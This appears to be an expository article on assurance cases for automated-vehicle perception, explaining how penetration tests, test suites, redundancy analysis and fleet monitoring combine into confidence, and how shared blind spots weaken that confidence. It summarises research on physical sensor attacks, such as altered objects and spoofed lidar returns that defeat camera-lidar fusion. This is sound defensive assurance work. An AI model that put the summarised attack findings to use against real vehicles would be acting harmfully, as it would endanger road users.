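# Combining different kinds of evidence into confidence that a vehicle's perception resists attack

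## The claim to be judged and the evidence for it

Perception is the part of an automated vehicle that turns raw sensor data into a description of which objects are nearby, where they are and how they move. The rest of the driving system steers and brakes based on that description. Someone who can falsify it from outside the vehicle, with a printed pattern, a laser or a projector, can therefore influence how the vehicle drives without touching its software. A developer who claims that perception withstands such interference usually has four kinds of evidence, none of them decisive alone: a report from hired attackers, a set of test results, an engineering analysis of the sensors and a record from vehicles on the road. An assessor has to decide how much confidence the four deserve together.

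Several methods exist for reaching that judgment. Eliminative argumentation lists the reasons for doubt and tries to remove them one by one. Assurance 2.0 examines the logic of an argument before anyone attaches probabilities to it. A Bayesian belief network calculates a probability from a graph of uncertain variables. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) classes eliminative argumentation as qualitative, Bayesian belief networks as quantitative and Assurance 2.0 as a mixture. All of these methods face the same difficulty here, which is that the four items of evidence may overlook the same attacks. Four favourable results may then justify little more confidence than one.

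### Perception and physical interference

Many automated vehicles combine three kinds of sensor. Cameras record images, lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, and radar does something similar with radio waves. Software then has to find the cars, people and signs in these data. Such tasks are hard to specify, as Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link*, so developers usually build the software using machine learning.

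Salay and colleagues describe a perception task as a function T that gives the correct description T(x) for every sensor frame x. The vehicle's perception component is a second function, C, meant to match T. A misperception is a frame for which C(x) differs from T(x). Misperceptions include false negatives, where the component misses a vehicle that is there, and false positives, where it reports one that is not. Many misperceptions are harmless. Missing a distant car may not affect the drive, but missing one close ahead may lead to a collision, often only after a sequence of bad frames. Salay and colleagues therefore work with patterns of misperception, such as all drives in which the component misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of the recorded states.

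Physical interference is a deliberate change to what the sensors receive. It takes three main forms:

- **Altered objects.** An attacker attaches a printed pattern, a film or a covering to an object, so that the learned detector no longer recognises what a human driver would see at once.
- **False laser returns.** A lidar unit works out distance from the arrival time of a pulse. A second laser at the roadside, firing at the right moments, can add points where nothing stands or corrupt the points that come from a real object.
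- **Misleading light.** A projector can paint a shape on the road surface, and a strong lamp aimed at a camera can wash out part of the image.

Encryption and access control do nothing against any of these, because the attacker never enters the vehicle's network.

Deliberate interference also undermines the usual way of measuring perception. The safety argument of Salay and colleagues puts an upper bound on the probability that misperception leads the vehicle to crash, taken over the drives that occur in operation. That probability depends on which frames turn up. Weather and traffic produce frames independently of the perception component's weaknesses, but an attacker looks for frames on which it fails.

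### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety or security. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way to diagram such arguments, adds to the definition that the system must operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment" (*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, 2025). *Assurance 2.0* (2020) traces the idea to the 1970s, when safety cases first had to include an argument explaining how design, checks and tests together ensure safety. In the 1990s, practitioners began to organise the argument around claims.

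A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that it concerns a property of a particular object. "Our perception is robust" hardly qualifies without specifying which perception, against what, and where. The top claim is the one the whole case supports. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe evidence as observations, measurements or experiments on the system or on its design, development and environment. An argument step justifies a parent claim from several subclaims, or a claim from a piece of evidence.

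Most steps hold only under some condition, and the statement of that condition is a sideclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby give a step this logical form, where ∧ stands for "and" and ⊃ for "implies":

(sideclaim ∧ subclaim 1 ∧ … ∧ subclaim n) ⊃ parent claim

Suppose a developer splits the claim "the vehicle withstands physical interference" into three subclaims, covering altered objects, false laser returns and misleading light. The sideclaim is that these three cover everything the attacker can do, singly and in combination. If a fourth kind of interference exists, all three subclaims can be true while the parent claim is false. Logically, the sideclaim is another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby set it apart so that reviewers give it separate attention. It may also need its own evidence.

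Real cases are large. Diemert and Weber counted between 261 and 503 nodes in each of six published arguments, with averages of 144 claims and 110 items of evidence. An example with one claim and four items of evidence is a small fragment of such a case, but it already has the problem of shared oversights.

### What the standards ask for

Three documents are most relevant to the subject. UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, covers the safety of vehicles that drive without human supervision. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in them.

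The current, third edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes how to build and evaluate a safety argument. It does not cover the details of information security, apart from a required Security Plan and some points specific to autonomous operation. It does cover physical attacks, and gives damage to a sensor as its example. Deceiving a sensor seems to count as a physical attack too, but that is an interpretation, and a developer who relies on it should say so in the safety case.

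UL 4600 requires the safety case to argue that the developer has carried out a sufficiently robust combination of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and road testing, according to a UL (2023) news story on the third edition. It sets no fixed number of test miles. The developer must make this argument for the initial vehicle and again for each software update. The developer must also argue that the installed sensors will detect the relevant objects, but UL 4600 does not require any particular sensor.

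ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), is a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineering association SAE International, and is still in its first edition. It sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems from concept to decommissioning. According to SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021), the standard defines processes and a common language for risk but prescribes no specific technology or solution. According to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, the standard also requires cybersecurity arguments.

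Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and last at least three years, with no change of scope or structure. Two companion documents are more relevant to the assessor's problem. PAS 8475 covers the feasibility of attacks and assurance levels, which scale the rigour of the engineering work, and TR 8477 covers verification and validation. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected publication date for both.

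ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), in December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It covers systems in series-production vehicles and describes properties of AI systems that ISO says can help "to construct a convincing safety assurance claim". According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers following the specification begin with an assurance argument and a set of AI safety requirements, then turn to data and model development. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from BSI, the British standards body, works through the phases for a learned object detector, which is close to the kind of component at issue here.

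*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable targets for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions and hand back to a driver on request. Salay and colleagues had complained of a similar gap in earlier safety cases, which did not connect a detector's accuracy with the vehicle's crash rate. The gap matters for any claim about a whole vehicle, including claims about security. A test suite may show that the detector survives an attack without showing what the vehicle does when the detector fails.

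The scope statements of UL 4600 and ISO/SAE 21434 give no formula for combining a penetration test, a test suite and a sensor analysis into one degree of confidence. UL 4600 comes closest because it requires the developer to defend the mix of evidence, but that defence is an argument whose form is largely up to the developer. UL lists guidance on assurance arguments among the topics of ISO/PAS 8800, and a developer working to that standard should check the guidance for any more specific rule. In practice, the assessor will have to choose a way to combine the evidence and justify it.

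### Confidence and failure rates

Confidence is the assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Although subjective, these numbers must follow the ordinary rules of probability. When people find it awkward to name a number, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking for a word and converting it: "very confident" becomes 0.99, "confident" 0.9, "neutral" 0.5 and "surprised" (if the claim were true) 0.1.

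A failure rate, unlike confidence, describes how often the system fails, and it can be part of a claim. For example, an assessor may have confidence 0.9 in the claim that fewer than one in 1,000 roadside attacks succeed. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that the claim is false, not a prediction that one attack in ten will succeed. If the claim is false, the true rate could be one in 500, or nearly every attack could succeed. Salay and colleagues cite a sample claim that includes both a failure rate of at most 89 crashes per million miles and a confidence of 95%.

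Bloomfield and Rushby use airliners to show how the two are connected. A catastrophic failure on an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. If engineers test a system for n hours without failure and know nothing else about it, they can give only about a 50% chance of another n hours without failure. They would therefore need around a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years, to support the required rate. But if they are already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, then after n hours without failure they can expect roughly another 10n hours free of critical failures. Most of the assurance therefore comes from evidence other than the test hours.

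This calculation assumes that tests are random and represent the conditions of use. Deliberate attacks violate this assumption because the attacker chooses the conditions. A low failure rate in normal traffic therefore does not directly estimate how often a prepared attack would work.

### Attacker models and shared blind spots

No system withstands every possible attacker, so a security claim needs limits. Evaluators set these limits in an attacker model, which lists the attacks, equipment, access and knowledge they assumed an attacker could use. For example, a model limited to roadside access excludes someone who has opened the car and reprogrammed a sensor, and a model limited to equipment that can be bought excludes a laboratory instrument built for the attack. Each exclusion makes the claim easier to support but less informative about attackers outside the model.

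An adaptive attacker studies the defence and its evaluation and chooses the attack accordingly. If a test suite contains printed patterns and single lasers, this attacker tries something that the suite leaves out. Ordinary hazards, such as fog, do not change in response to what a developer has tested.

A shared blind spot is a class of attacks that several pieces of evidence would all fail to reveal for the same reason. For example, an attack might remove a car from the data of several sensors at once. Penetration tests and a test suite that cover one sensor at a time would miss it. So would a redundancy analysis based on the assumption that at least one sensor remains sound, and monitoring software that raises an alarm only when the sensors disagree. Each piece of work can be competent and still miss the attack, because all of them rest on the assumption that attackers disturb only one sensor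 at a time.

In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) warn against the corresponding mistake in the safety engineering of automated vehicles. They recommend diverse components but say that developers should not assume independent failures, and should base estimates of correlation on experiments where possible. They also want an assurance case to address whether the vehicle will remain trustworthy as threats evolve. Their warning about independence concerns the parts of a vehicle, but it applies equally to the evidence, because evaluators can also share errors.

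### An invented example

The following vehicle, its developer and all its numbers are invented. The developer makes this top claim:

*An attacker with roadside access and purchasable equipment cannot make the vehicle miss a stopped car in its lane.*

"Miss" here means that the perception output omits the stopped car for so long that the vehicle fails to brake in time. A single dropped frame does not count. Because the claim uses the word "cannot", one reproducible attack within the stated limits is enough to refute it. The claim limits the attacker's access and equipment but not their knowledge, so it has to hold against an adaptive attacker who has read about the sensors and the tests.

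The developer offers four items of evidence, all favourable. Before looking at them, the assessor gives the claim a prior probability of 0.5.

| Evidence | Favourable result | Probability of this result if the claim is true | Probability of this result if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | No open finding at the end | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Test suite | All 3,000 attack scenarios passed | 0.95 | 0.20 |
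| Redundancy analysis of camera, lidar and radar | Defeating one sensor does not defeat the combined output | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Fleet monitoring | One year without an alarm | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The 0.95 is below 1 because a resistant vehicle can still produce unfavourable results. A dirty lens might set off an alarm, or the testers might leave open a finding that could never make the vehicle miss a stopped car. The 0.20 is more troublesome because it means that, among vehicles that such an attacker can cause to miss a stopped car, the assessor expects one in five to pass all 3,000 scenarios anyway, and one in five to get a favourable result on each of the other items. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, determines how far one favourable result should raise confidence.

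Real items of evidence are unlikely to have identical rates. A skilled penetration test may provide strong evidence, while a year without an alarm may provide very little if nobody attacked the fleet. The rates are equal here so that any difference in the final figure comes from the method of combination. They describe each item separately, so they don't show whether the misleading results tend to occur on the same vehicles. Two assessors who accept every number in the table but disagree on this point can reach very different degrees of confidence.

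## What each piece of evidence shows on its own

The invented example gives all four items of evidence the same two probabilities, 0.95 and 0.20. A real assessor has to estimate both probabilities for each item before combining the items, since a good method of combination cannot correct a bad estimate. The second is harder to estimate because it is the probability of a favourable result from a vehicle that an attacker can defeat, and a list of favourable results does not give that probability.

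### Measured and useful claims

Assurance 2.0 brings evidence into an argument in two steps. The evidence first supports a measured claim, which states what somebody observed, and this then supports a useful claim, which states what the observation means for the property at issue. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives "no failures in n tests" as an example of a measured claim and "achieved reliability 0.99" as a useful one. To infer the second from the first, a developer needs a theory of testing that explains why such tests support that reliability. The developer also has to support the measured claim by showing that the tested item was the real one and that the procedure was sound.

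Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the gap with a case from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because every aircraft in the count had survived, the data supported the measured claim that the fuselage can take the most damage. They did not show that the fuselage needed armour, although they seemed to. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

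In the example, the useful claim is the top claim each time, but each item needs a different assumption to get there.

| Evidence | Measured claim | What the step to the top claim assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | A particular team, with particular time, equipment and access, had no open finding at the end | The team would have found a working attack if one existed |
| Test suite | The vehicle passed all 3,000 scenarios | The scenarios represent every attack open to a roadside attacker |
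| Redundancy analysis | Engineers concluded from the design that defeating one sensor does not defeat the combined output | Attackers defeat one sensor at a time, and the other sensors suffice |
| Fleet monitoring | The monitoring software raised no alarm for a year | Somebody attacked the fleet, and a successful attack would have raised an alarm |

The fleet record has a weakness similar to that of the bullet holes. It can contain only the attacks that the monitoring software detects, because an attack that deceives both the perception and that software raises no alarm. How much confidence a year without alarms justifies depends on how many attacks there were, which a later section discusses.

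### The likelihood ratio

Let C be the claim, ¬C its negation and E the favourable result. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of the result in the two cases, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

likelihood ratio = P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)

In the example, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to update confidence, and is simplest to apply with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by one minus its probability. The assessor multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. A prior of 0.50 means odds of 1, so one favourable result raises the odds to 4.75. Confidence is then 4.75/5.75 = 0.826, and doubt falls from 0.50 to 0.174.

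The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is Good's confirmation measure, which the statistician I. J. Good developed with Alan Turing during wartime codebreaking. In base 10, it is 0.68 for each item in the example. It is zero when the result is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, and negative when the result counts against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby find estimating the measure useful in practice because the assessor has to consider P(E | ¬C), and so take the opposing view. They recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false.

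The figure for vulnerable vehicles affects the final confidence much more than the figure for resistant ones. Raising the 0.95 to 1 would raise the final confidence only from 0.826 to 0.833. Changing the 0.20 to 0.05 would raise it to 0.95, and changing it to 0.50 would lower it to 0.655. Treating a clean report as proof amounts to setting the figure for vulnerable vehicles to zero, which assumes that the evaluators could not have missed anything.

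Confidence can be high after a weak test if it was already high before the test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a software testing example with admittedly made-up probabilities. Correct software passes with probability 98.53% and incorrect software with probability 33.07%, so correct software is only about 3 times as likely to pass. After a pass, the probability that the software is correct is 99.49%, but their assumptions already imply 98.51% before the test.

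The doubt that remains after the test also depends on the assessor's starting confidence, so it should not be confused with the 0.20. An assessor who started at 0.10 instead of 0.50 would end at only 0.345 after the same favourable result, leaving a doubt of 0.655. People often make this error with medical tests. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a disease that 1% of people have and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone with a positive result has about a 9% chance of having the disease, but experimental subjects answered 85% on average.

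### The test suite

A rate of about 0.20 can come from simple sampling. Consider all the attack scenarios that the developer's scenario generator could produce, with every combination of printed pattern, laser timing, distance, speed and lighting. Suppose that the vehicle fails in 0.05% of this space and that the developer draws 3,000 scenarios from it independently and at random. Each draw avoids the failures with probability 0.9995, so the probability that all 3,000 avoid them is

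0.9995^3000 ≈ 0.22

More than one in five vehicles with this weakness would therefore pass the whole suite. That share depends strongly on the size of the failing region.

| Share of the scenario space where the vehicle fails | Failures expected in 3,000 random scenarios | Probability of passing all 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15 | less than 0.000001 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.05 |
| 0.05% | 1.5 | 0.22 |
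| 0.01% | 0.3 | 0.74 |
| 0.001% | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Nobody knows the true share in advance, so the assessor's 0.20 has to be an average over the ways the claim might be false, weighted by the probability of each. A clean run nearly rules out large failing regions but provides very little evidence against small ones.

Statisticians usually summarise a run without failures by the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, 3/n is a good approximation to the upper 95% confidence bound on its probability (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*). The rule follows from the calculation above, because (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05 when p is about 3/n. For 3,000 scenarios the bound is 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is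 safe because no patient has been harmed yet.

The bound, however, is of little use for the top claim. A vehicle that fails in 0.05% of scenarios is well within the bound, yet the claim is false for that vehicle, because an attacker needs only one scenario that works. The 95% means that if the true share were above 0.1%, 3,000 tests without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the assessor's confidence in the claim. The bound also applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way as the tests. An attacker who has found a scenario that works will use it repeatedly, and the failure rate on those chosen inputs may be close to 1.

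In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much faster a search can find failures than random testing. They tested two learned agents, one driving a simulated car and one keeping a simulated humanoid robot on its feet, without attacking the sensors. They used records from earlier, weaker versions of each agent to train a second model that predicted where failures were likely. Their search drew many possible starting conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

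In the median driving case, random testing needed about 1,000 episodes to find a crash, while the search needed about five. For the humanoid, the figures were 110,000 and 33. Even 300,000 random episodes, about as many as the humanoid's training took, would have left more than a 5% chance of seeing no failure. Uesato and colleagues warn that such a result creates a false sense of safety.

In the example, a random tester needs 2,000 scenarios on average to hit a failing region of 0.05%. A search with the driving experiment's median speed-up of 198 times would need about ten. That speed-up may not carry over to lasers and printed patterns, and a roadside attacker may have no training records to learn from, but the top claim doesn't limit what the attacker knows. Uesato and colleagues also restricted their search to situations that random testing could have produced, while an attacker can use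 a pattern that the developer's generator does not contain.

A developer can search for failures too, and finding none in a good search is stronger evidence than finding none in random draws. Replaying old failures is a poor substitute for a search, because an agent can learn to handle the cases it has already met and keep its other weaknesses. When Uesato and colleagues reran the starting conditions that had caused crashes in training, they found no failures in the driving agents, although those agents still crashed on other tracks. Similarly, perception software trained against a suite of published attacks may pass that suite and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

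A count of 3,000 tests can mislead because it doesn't show whether the tests are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby rightly treat the whole test campaign as the evidence, rather than each individual test. Suppose the 3,000 scenarios are 30 attack designs, each run under 100 conditions, and a design works either in all the conditions or in none. If 0.05% of possible designs work, a vulnerable vehicle passes every test with probability 0.9995^30, or about 0.985, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the vehicle resists attack.

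The strength of test evidence also depends on the test oracle, the rule for deciding whether a run counts as a pass. In Bloomfield and Rushby's software example, much of the weakness comes from the oracle. Adding a requirement that the specification be testable, which makes a correct oracle more likely, lowers the probability that incorrect software passes from 33.07% to 13.33% and raises the likelihood ratio from about 3 to about 7.5. For the stopped car, the oracle has to judge whether the vehicle would still have braked in time. If it only checks whether the detector finds the car in most frames, it could pass a run that would have ended in a collision.

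### The penetration test

Penetration testers search for failures instead of sampling them, so one team's report may deserve as much weight as thousands of random scenarios. Its weight depends on how likely that team was to find nothing on a vulnerable vehicle. According to guidance published by Cybertzar, a well-scoped test can show that the parts examined were free of common or already published weaknesses on the day of the test. This is narrower than the top claim, which also covers attacks that are neither common nor publicly known.

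Skilled testers differ widely in what they find. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals each spent up to ten hours of active work testing the same university network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 distinct valid vulnerabilities, but each person found between 3 and 13. Most testers found the same two vulnerabilities, while most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

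Three flaws in that network show how this variation affects how much a clean report proves. Eight of the ten testers found a flaw that let them run commands on a Windows machine. Six found a flaw in a server with a modern web interface, but none found the same flaw in an older server. Its encryption was so outdated that their browsers wouldn't load the page, and they gave up.

If a vehicle had a single weakness that 80% of testers would find, one tester would return a clean report with probability 0.20, the figure in the example. If 10% of testers would find it, that probability would be 0.90, and a clean report would raise confidence only from 0.50 to 0.51. It would take 16 independent testers to bring the probability that all their reports are clean below 0.20. More testers with the same browsers would not have helped find a weakness like the one in the older server.

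These rates come from ten people testing a computer network, so an assessor should not apply them directly to vehicles. Lin and colleagues also note that most penetration tests last one to two weeks, longer than theirs. But the variation between people is a reason for caution about a single team's report, which is often all a vehicle developer has. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities* (2022), a comparison of detection techniques on a Java application, took its efficiency figures from a graduate class because one unusually strong or weak participant or team could otherwise have distorted them.

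The length of the engagement matters too. Suppose that a suitable team needs T hours on average to find a working attack and, until it succeeds, has the same chance of finding it in each hour. The probability of finding nothing in h hours is then e^(−h/T). If T is 100 hours, an 80-hour engagement on a vulnerable vehicle has a 45% chance of ending with a clean report, and the developer would have to pay for about 161 hours to reduce that chance to the 20% in the example. Extra hours help only if the team is able to find the attack. If half the teams that the developer might have hired lack the necessary knowledge of optics, the probability of a clean report stays above 50% however long the engagement lasts. Lin and colleagues found no correlation between active time at the keyboard and success.

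Access has a similar effect. An attacker may have studied the same sensors for months and practised on a similar car. Testers who receive only the vehicle and a stretch of road are weaker than the attacker in the top claim, unless they get enough time or inside information to compensate. An assessor should therefore ask what the developer told the team, what equipment they had and which attacks they tried, including those that failed. A pattern that hid the stopped car for half a second may not have counted as a finding, but it suggests where a better attacker would begin.

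Finally, "no open finding at the end" may mean that the team found attacks and the developer fixed them. A retest can show that a reported attack no longer works, but a slightly different one might still work.

### The redundancy analysis

The redundancy analysis is an argument, and nobody need have observed the vehicle at all. Its measured claim is that engineers examined the design and reached a favourable conclusion. Whether that conclusion holds for the vehicle depends on several premises:

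- An attacker defeats only one sensor at a time.
- The two remaining sensors can detect a stopped car in all the conditions in which the vehicle drives. Radar software that discards stationary objects, for instance, would contribute nothing here.
- The software that merges the sensor data gives the two sound sensors enough weight. A deceived camera that confidently reports a clear road may do more damage than a blinded camera that reports a fault.
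- The vehicle on the road has the design that the engineers analysed.

Engineers can test the second and third premises by disabling or deceiving one sensor at a time and checking whether the car stays in the combined output. They can check the fourth by inspection. Single-sensor testing cannot support the first, which is about attackers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a related doubt: historical evidence may indicate that designing a system to withstand a single sensor failure is sufficient, but more sensors can always fail. That history is some guide to accidental failures, but an attacker who knows that the vehicle can lose one sensor has a reason to attack two.

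This limits how much the analysis can raise confidence. Suppose half of vulnerable vehicles can be defeated only by attacking several sensors at once. The engineers will reach a favourable conclusion about these vehicles with probability 0.95, the same as for resistant ones. Even if they catch every vehicle in the other half, a vulnerable vehicle will receive a favourable result with probability 0.475. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.67 instead of 0.83. To defend the figure of 0.20, the assessor would have to believe that at most about a fifth of vulnerable vehicles can be defeated only in this way.

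## What the pieces of evidence take for granted together

A redundancy analysis can give a favourable result for a vehicle that an attacker could defeat by disturbing several sensors at once. Before combining it with the other three items, the assessor has to find out whether those items would have exposed the same attack. The error rates in the example are not enough to determine this. A vulnerable vehicle gets four favourable results with probability 0.20^4 = 0.0016 (1 in 625) if the items' errors are independent, but with probability 0.20 (1 in 5) if all four are wrong about the same vehicles.

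Write E₁ and E₂ for two favourable results and ¬C for the claim being false. The two results are independent among vulnerable vehicles if

P(E₂ | E₁ and ¬C) = P(E₂ | ¬C)

For a vehicle that an attacker can defeat, a clean penetration test must therefore not make a clean test suite any more likely. Usually it does, because the weaknesses of vulnerable vehicles range from ones that any competent team would find to ones that hardly anyone would. If a vulnerable vehicle gets a clean penetration test, its weakness is probably obscure, so the test suite is likely to miss it too.

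An assessor can look for this dependence without any calculation. They take an assumption behind the evidence, imagine an attack that violates it, and ask of each item whether the developer would still have reported a favourable result. If the answer is yes for two or more items, this indicates that those items share a blind spot.

### Four assumptions

| Assumption | Penetration test | Test suite | Redundancy analysis | Fleet monitoring |
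|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker disturbs one sensor at a time | Needed if the scope treats camera, lidar and radar as separate jobs | Needed if no scenario contains coordinated interference with two sensors | Always needed | Needed if an alarm requires the sensors to disagree |
| Attacks come from published lists | Partly needed: testers start from known techniques but can improvise | Needed if the generator contains only known attacks | Needed for the list of ways to defeat a sensor | Needed if alarms look for known attacks |
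| The attacker does not know the defence | Needed if the team received no design documents | Needed if nobody searched for weaknesses in the current software | Needed if the attacker could pick the sensor that dominates the combined output | Needed, since someone who knows the alarm threshold can stay below it |
| A monitor would notice the effects | Hardly needed: testers watch the vehicle itself | Needed only if the pass rule relies on the vehicle's own fault reports | Needed if the software must recognise a deceived sensor before ignoring it | Always needed |

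Most of the entries are conditional, and the developer's documents should show whether the conditions hold. For the 3,000 scenarios, the assessor should check whether any combines a printed pattern with false laser returns, and whether the two are consistent about what is on the road. Some entries are easy to change. For example, if the penetration testers are given the design documents, their result no longer depends on the attacker not knowing the design.

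The penetration test can also compensate for a weakness in the fleet record, because testers can see whether the vehicle brakes without relying on an alarm. This helps only if they tried attacks that the monitoring software would not detect.

### One threat analysis, four omissions

Shared assumptions often originate in the threat analysis, which security engineers write early in development to list possible attacks and rate how feasible and harmful each one is. Suppose the analysis in the example lists three attacks: a printed pattern that deceives the camera, a laser that deceives the lidar and a transmitter that deceives the radar. Nobody considered that one object might deceive two sensors, so the analysis omits that attack.

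Four groups then work from this document. The manager who hires the penetration testers copies the three entries into their contract. The test engineers build a family of scenarios for each entry. The engineers responsible for the redundancy analysis remove the affected sensor in each case and check that the other two suffice. The monitoring team writes an alarm for each entry. All four groups do their work correctly but miss the same attack.

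Reviews may not catch a threat missing from the list. A reviewer who checks that every listed threat has a test, an analysis and an alarm starts from that same list, so coverage will look complete. The assessor should therefore ask each group where its attacks came from. If they all came from the same document, the four results depend on that document being complete.

Separate threat analyses would help, though perhaps less than one might expect. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a classic software experiment in which students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program was run on one million tests. Six programs never failed, but at least two failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. This was about ten times as many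 coincidences as there would have been with independent failures at the same individual rates. Some inputs were hard to handle correctly, and several students got them wrong without copying from each other.

Different teams may find attacks on several sensors hard to think of or carry out for similar reasons. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in the survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), point out that such attacks require expertise in signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering, while most research groups specialise in one or two of these fields. The attacks also require costly equipment and precise coordination. A penetration-testing team and a group of test engineers could both leave out such attacks for these reasons, even if they shared no documents.

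### An object that camera and lidar both missed

Developers combine sensors partly because one can fail without affecting the others. Guesmi and Shafique (2024) write in *Navigating Threats* that the core assumption of sensor fusion, the merging of data from several sensors, is that at least one sensor usually provides reliable information. Researchers had also recommended fusion as a general defence against attacks on a single sensor.

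Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested this assumption directly. They looked for one physical object that both sensors would miss, so that neither could correct the other. The object looked like something ordinary on a road, such as a slightly worn traffic cone, but they altered its shape because shape affects both the camera image and the laser returns, whereas a sticker mainly affects the image. They targeted the fusion algorithms in Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems.

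| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes | The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time |
| 3D-printed object and a real lidar on a vehicle | The lidar system missed the object in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature scene with real camera and lidar, 20 positions | Both missed the object in 85–90% of cases |
| Apollo in a driving simulator, 100 runs | The vehicle hit the object every time, but never hit a normal cone |

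The attackers knew the fusion algorithm completely. This is a strong assumption, but the top claim in the example allows it. Attackers also did not always need exact knowledge, because objects designed against one fusion algorithm defeated others about 75% of the time on average.

Two differences from the example matter more. The fusion algorithms used camera and lidar but no radar, and the object hid only itself, whereas an attacker would have to hide a stopped car to refute the claim. Khan and colleagues partly fill the radar gap with a study by Zhu and others, in which physical objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at once and got past the redundancy checks.

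An attacker may not need to deceive every sensor. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey that follows sensor attacks through to the vehicle's behaviour, describes an attack by Hallyburton and others that changed only the lidar data but made that data dominate the fused result. Such an attack contradicts the redundancy analysis, since defeating one sensor defeats the combined output.

### What later research tested

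Few researchers have examined attacks on sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and identified 20 attack methods. Only seven studies attacked systems that fuse sensors, and only four of these coordinated interference with several sensors. Fifteen of the 48 included real-world tests. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones, and found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been evaluated under sensor fusion. The two surveys cover some of the same papers, so their counts are not independent confirmation.

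A test suite based on this literature will have the same gaps. It might contain dozens of printed patterns and laser attacks but nothing aimed at the fusion software. Khan and colleagues do not claim that their list of 20 methods is complete, and they expect new ones, particularly coordinated attacks on several sensors. They also found that researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend adding fusion without testing whether it would stop the attack, so a developer who cites such a recommendation in a redundancy analysis is relying on an untested assumption.

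However, researchers did not test most of the 59 attacks under fusion, so nobody knows how many would have succeeded, and the low counts don't show that fusion is weak. The literature gives little evidence either way, which is a reason to keep the likelihood ratio of the redundancy analysis modest.

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for lidar perception, provides more systematic evidence on one part of the problem by testing how nine modern object detectors respond to false or missing laser returns. The researchers modified recordings from 195 real drives of about 20 seconds each, producing more than 460,000 point clouds (the sets of three-dimensional points that a lidar records). Half of the twelve attack settings added a vehicle that was not there, and the other half removed points around a real vehicle.

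The four detectors below show the range of results. Each cell gives an attack's lowest and highest success rates across its six settings.

| Detector | Input | Real vehicle missed | False vehicle reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar, one frame | 77–100% | 10–32% |
| LoGoNet | Camera and lidar, one frame | 68–100% | 11–37% |
| MSF-8f | Lidar, eight frames | 54–99% | 14–54% |
| PTT | Lidar, 32 frames | 50–99% | 14–50% |

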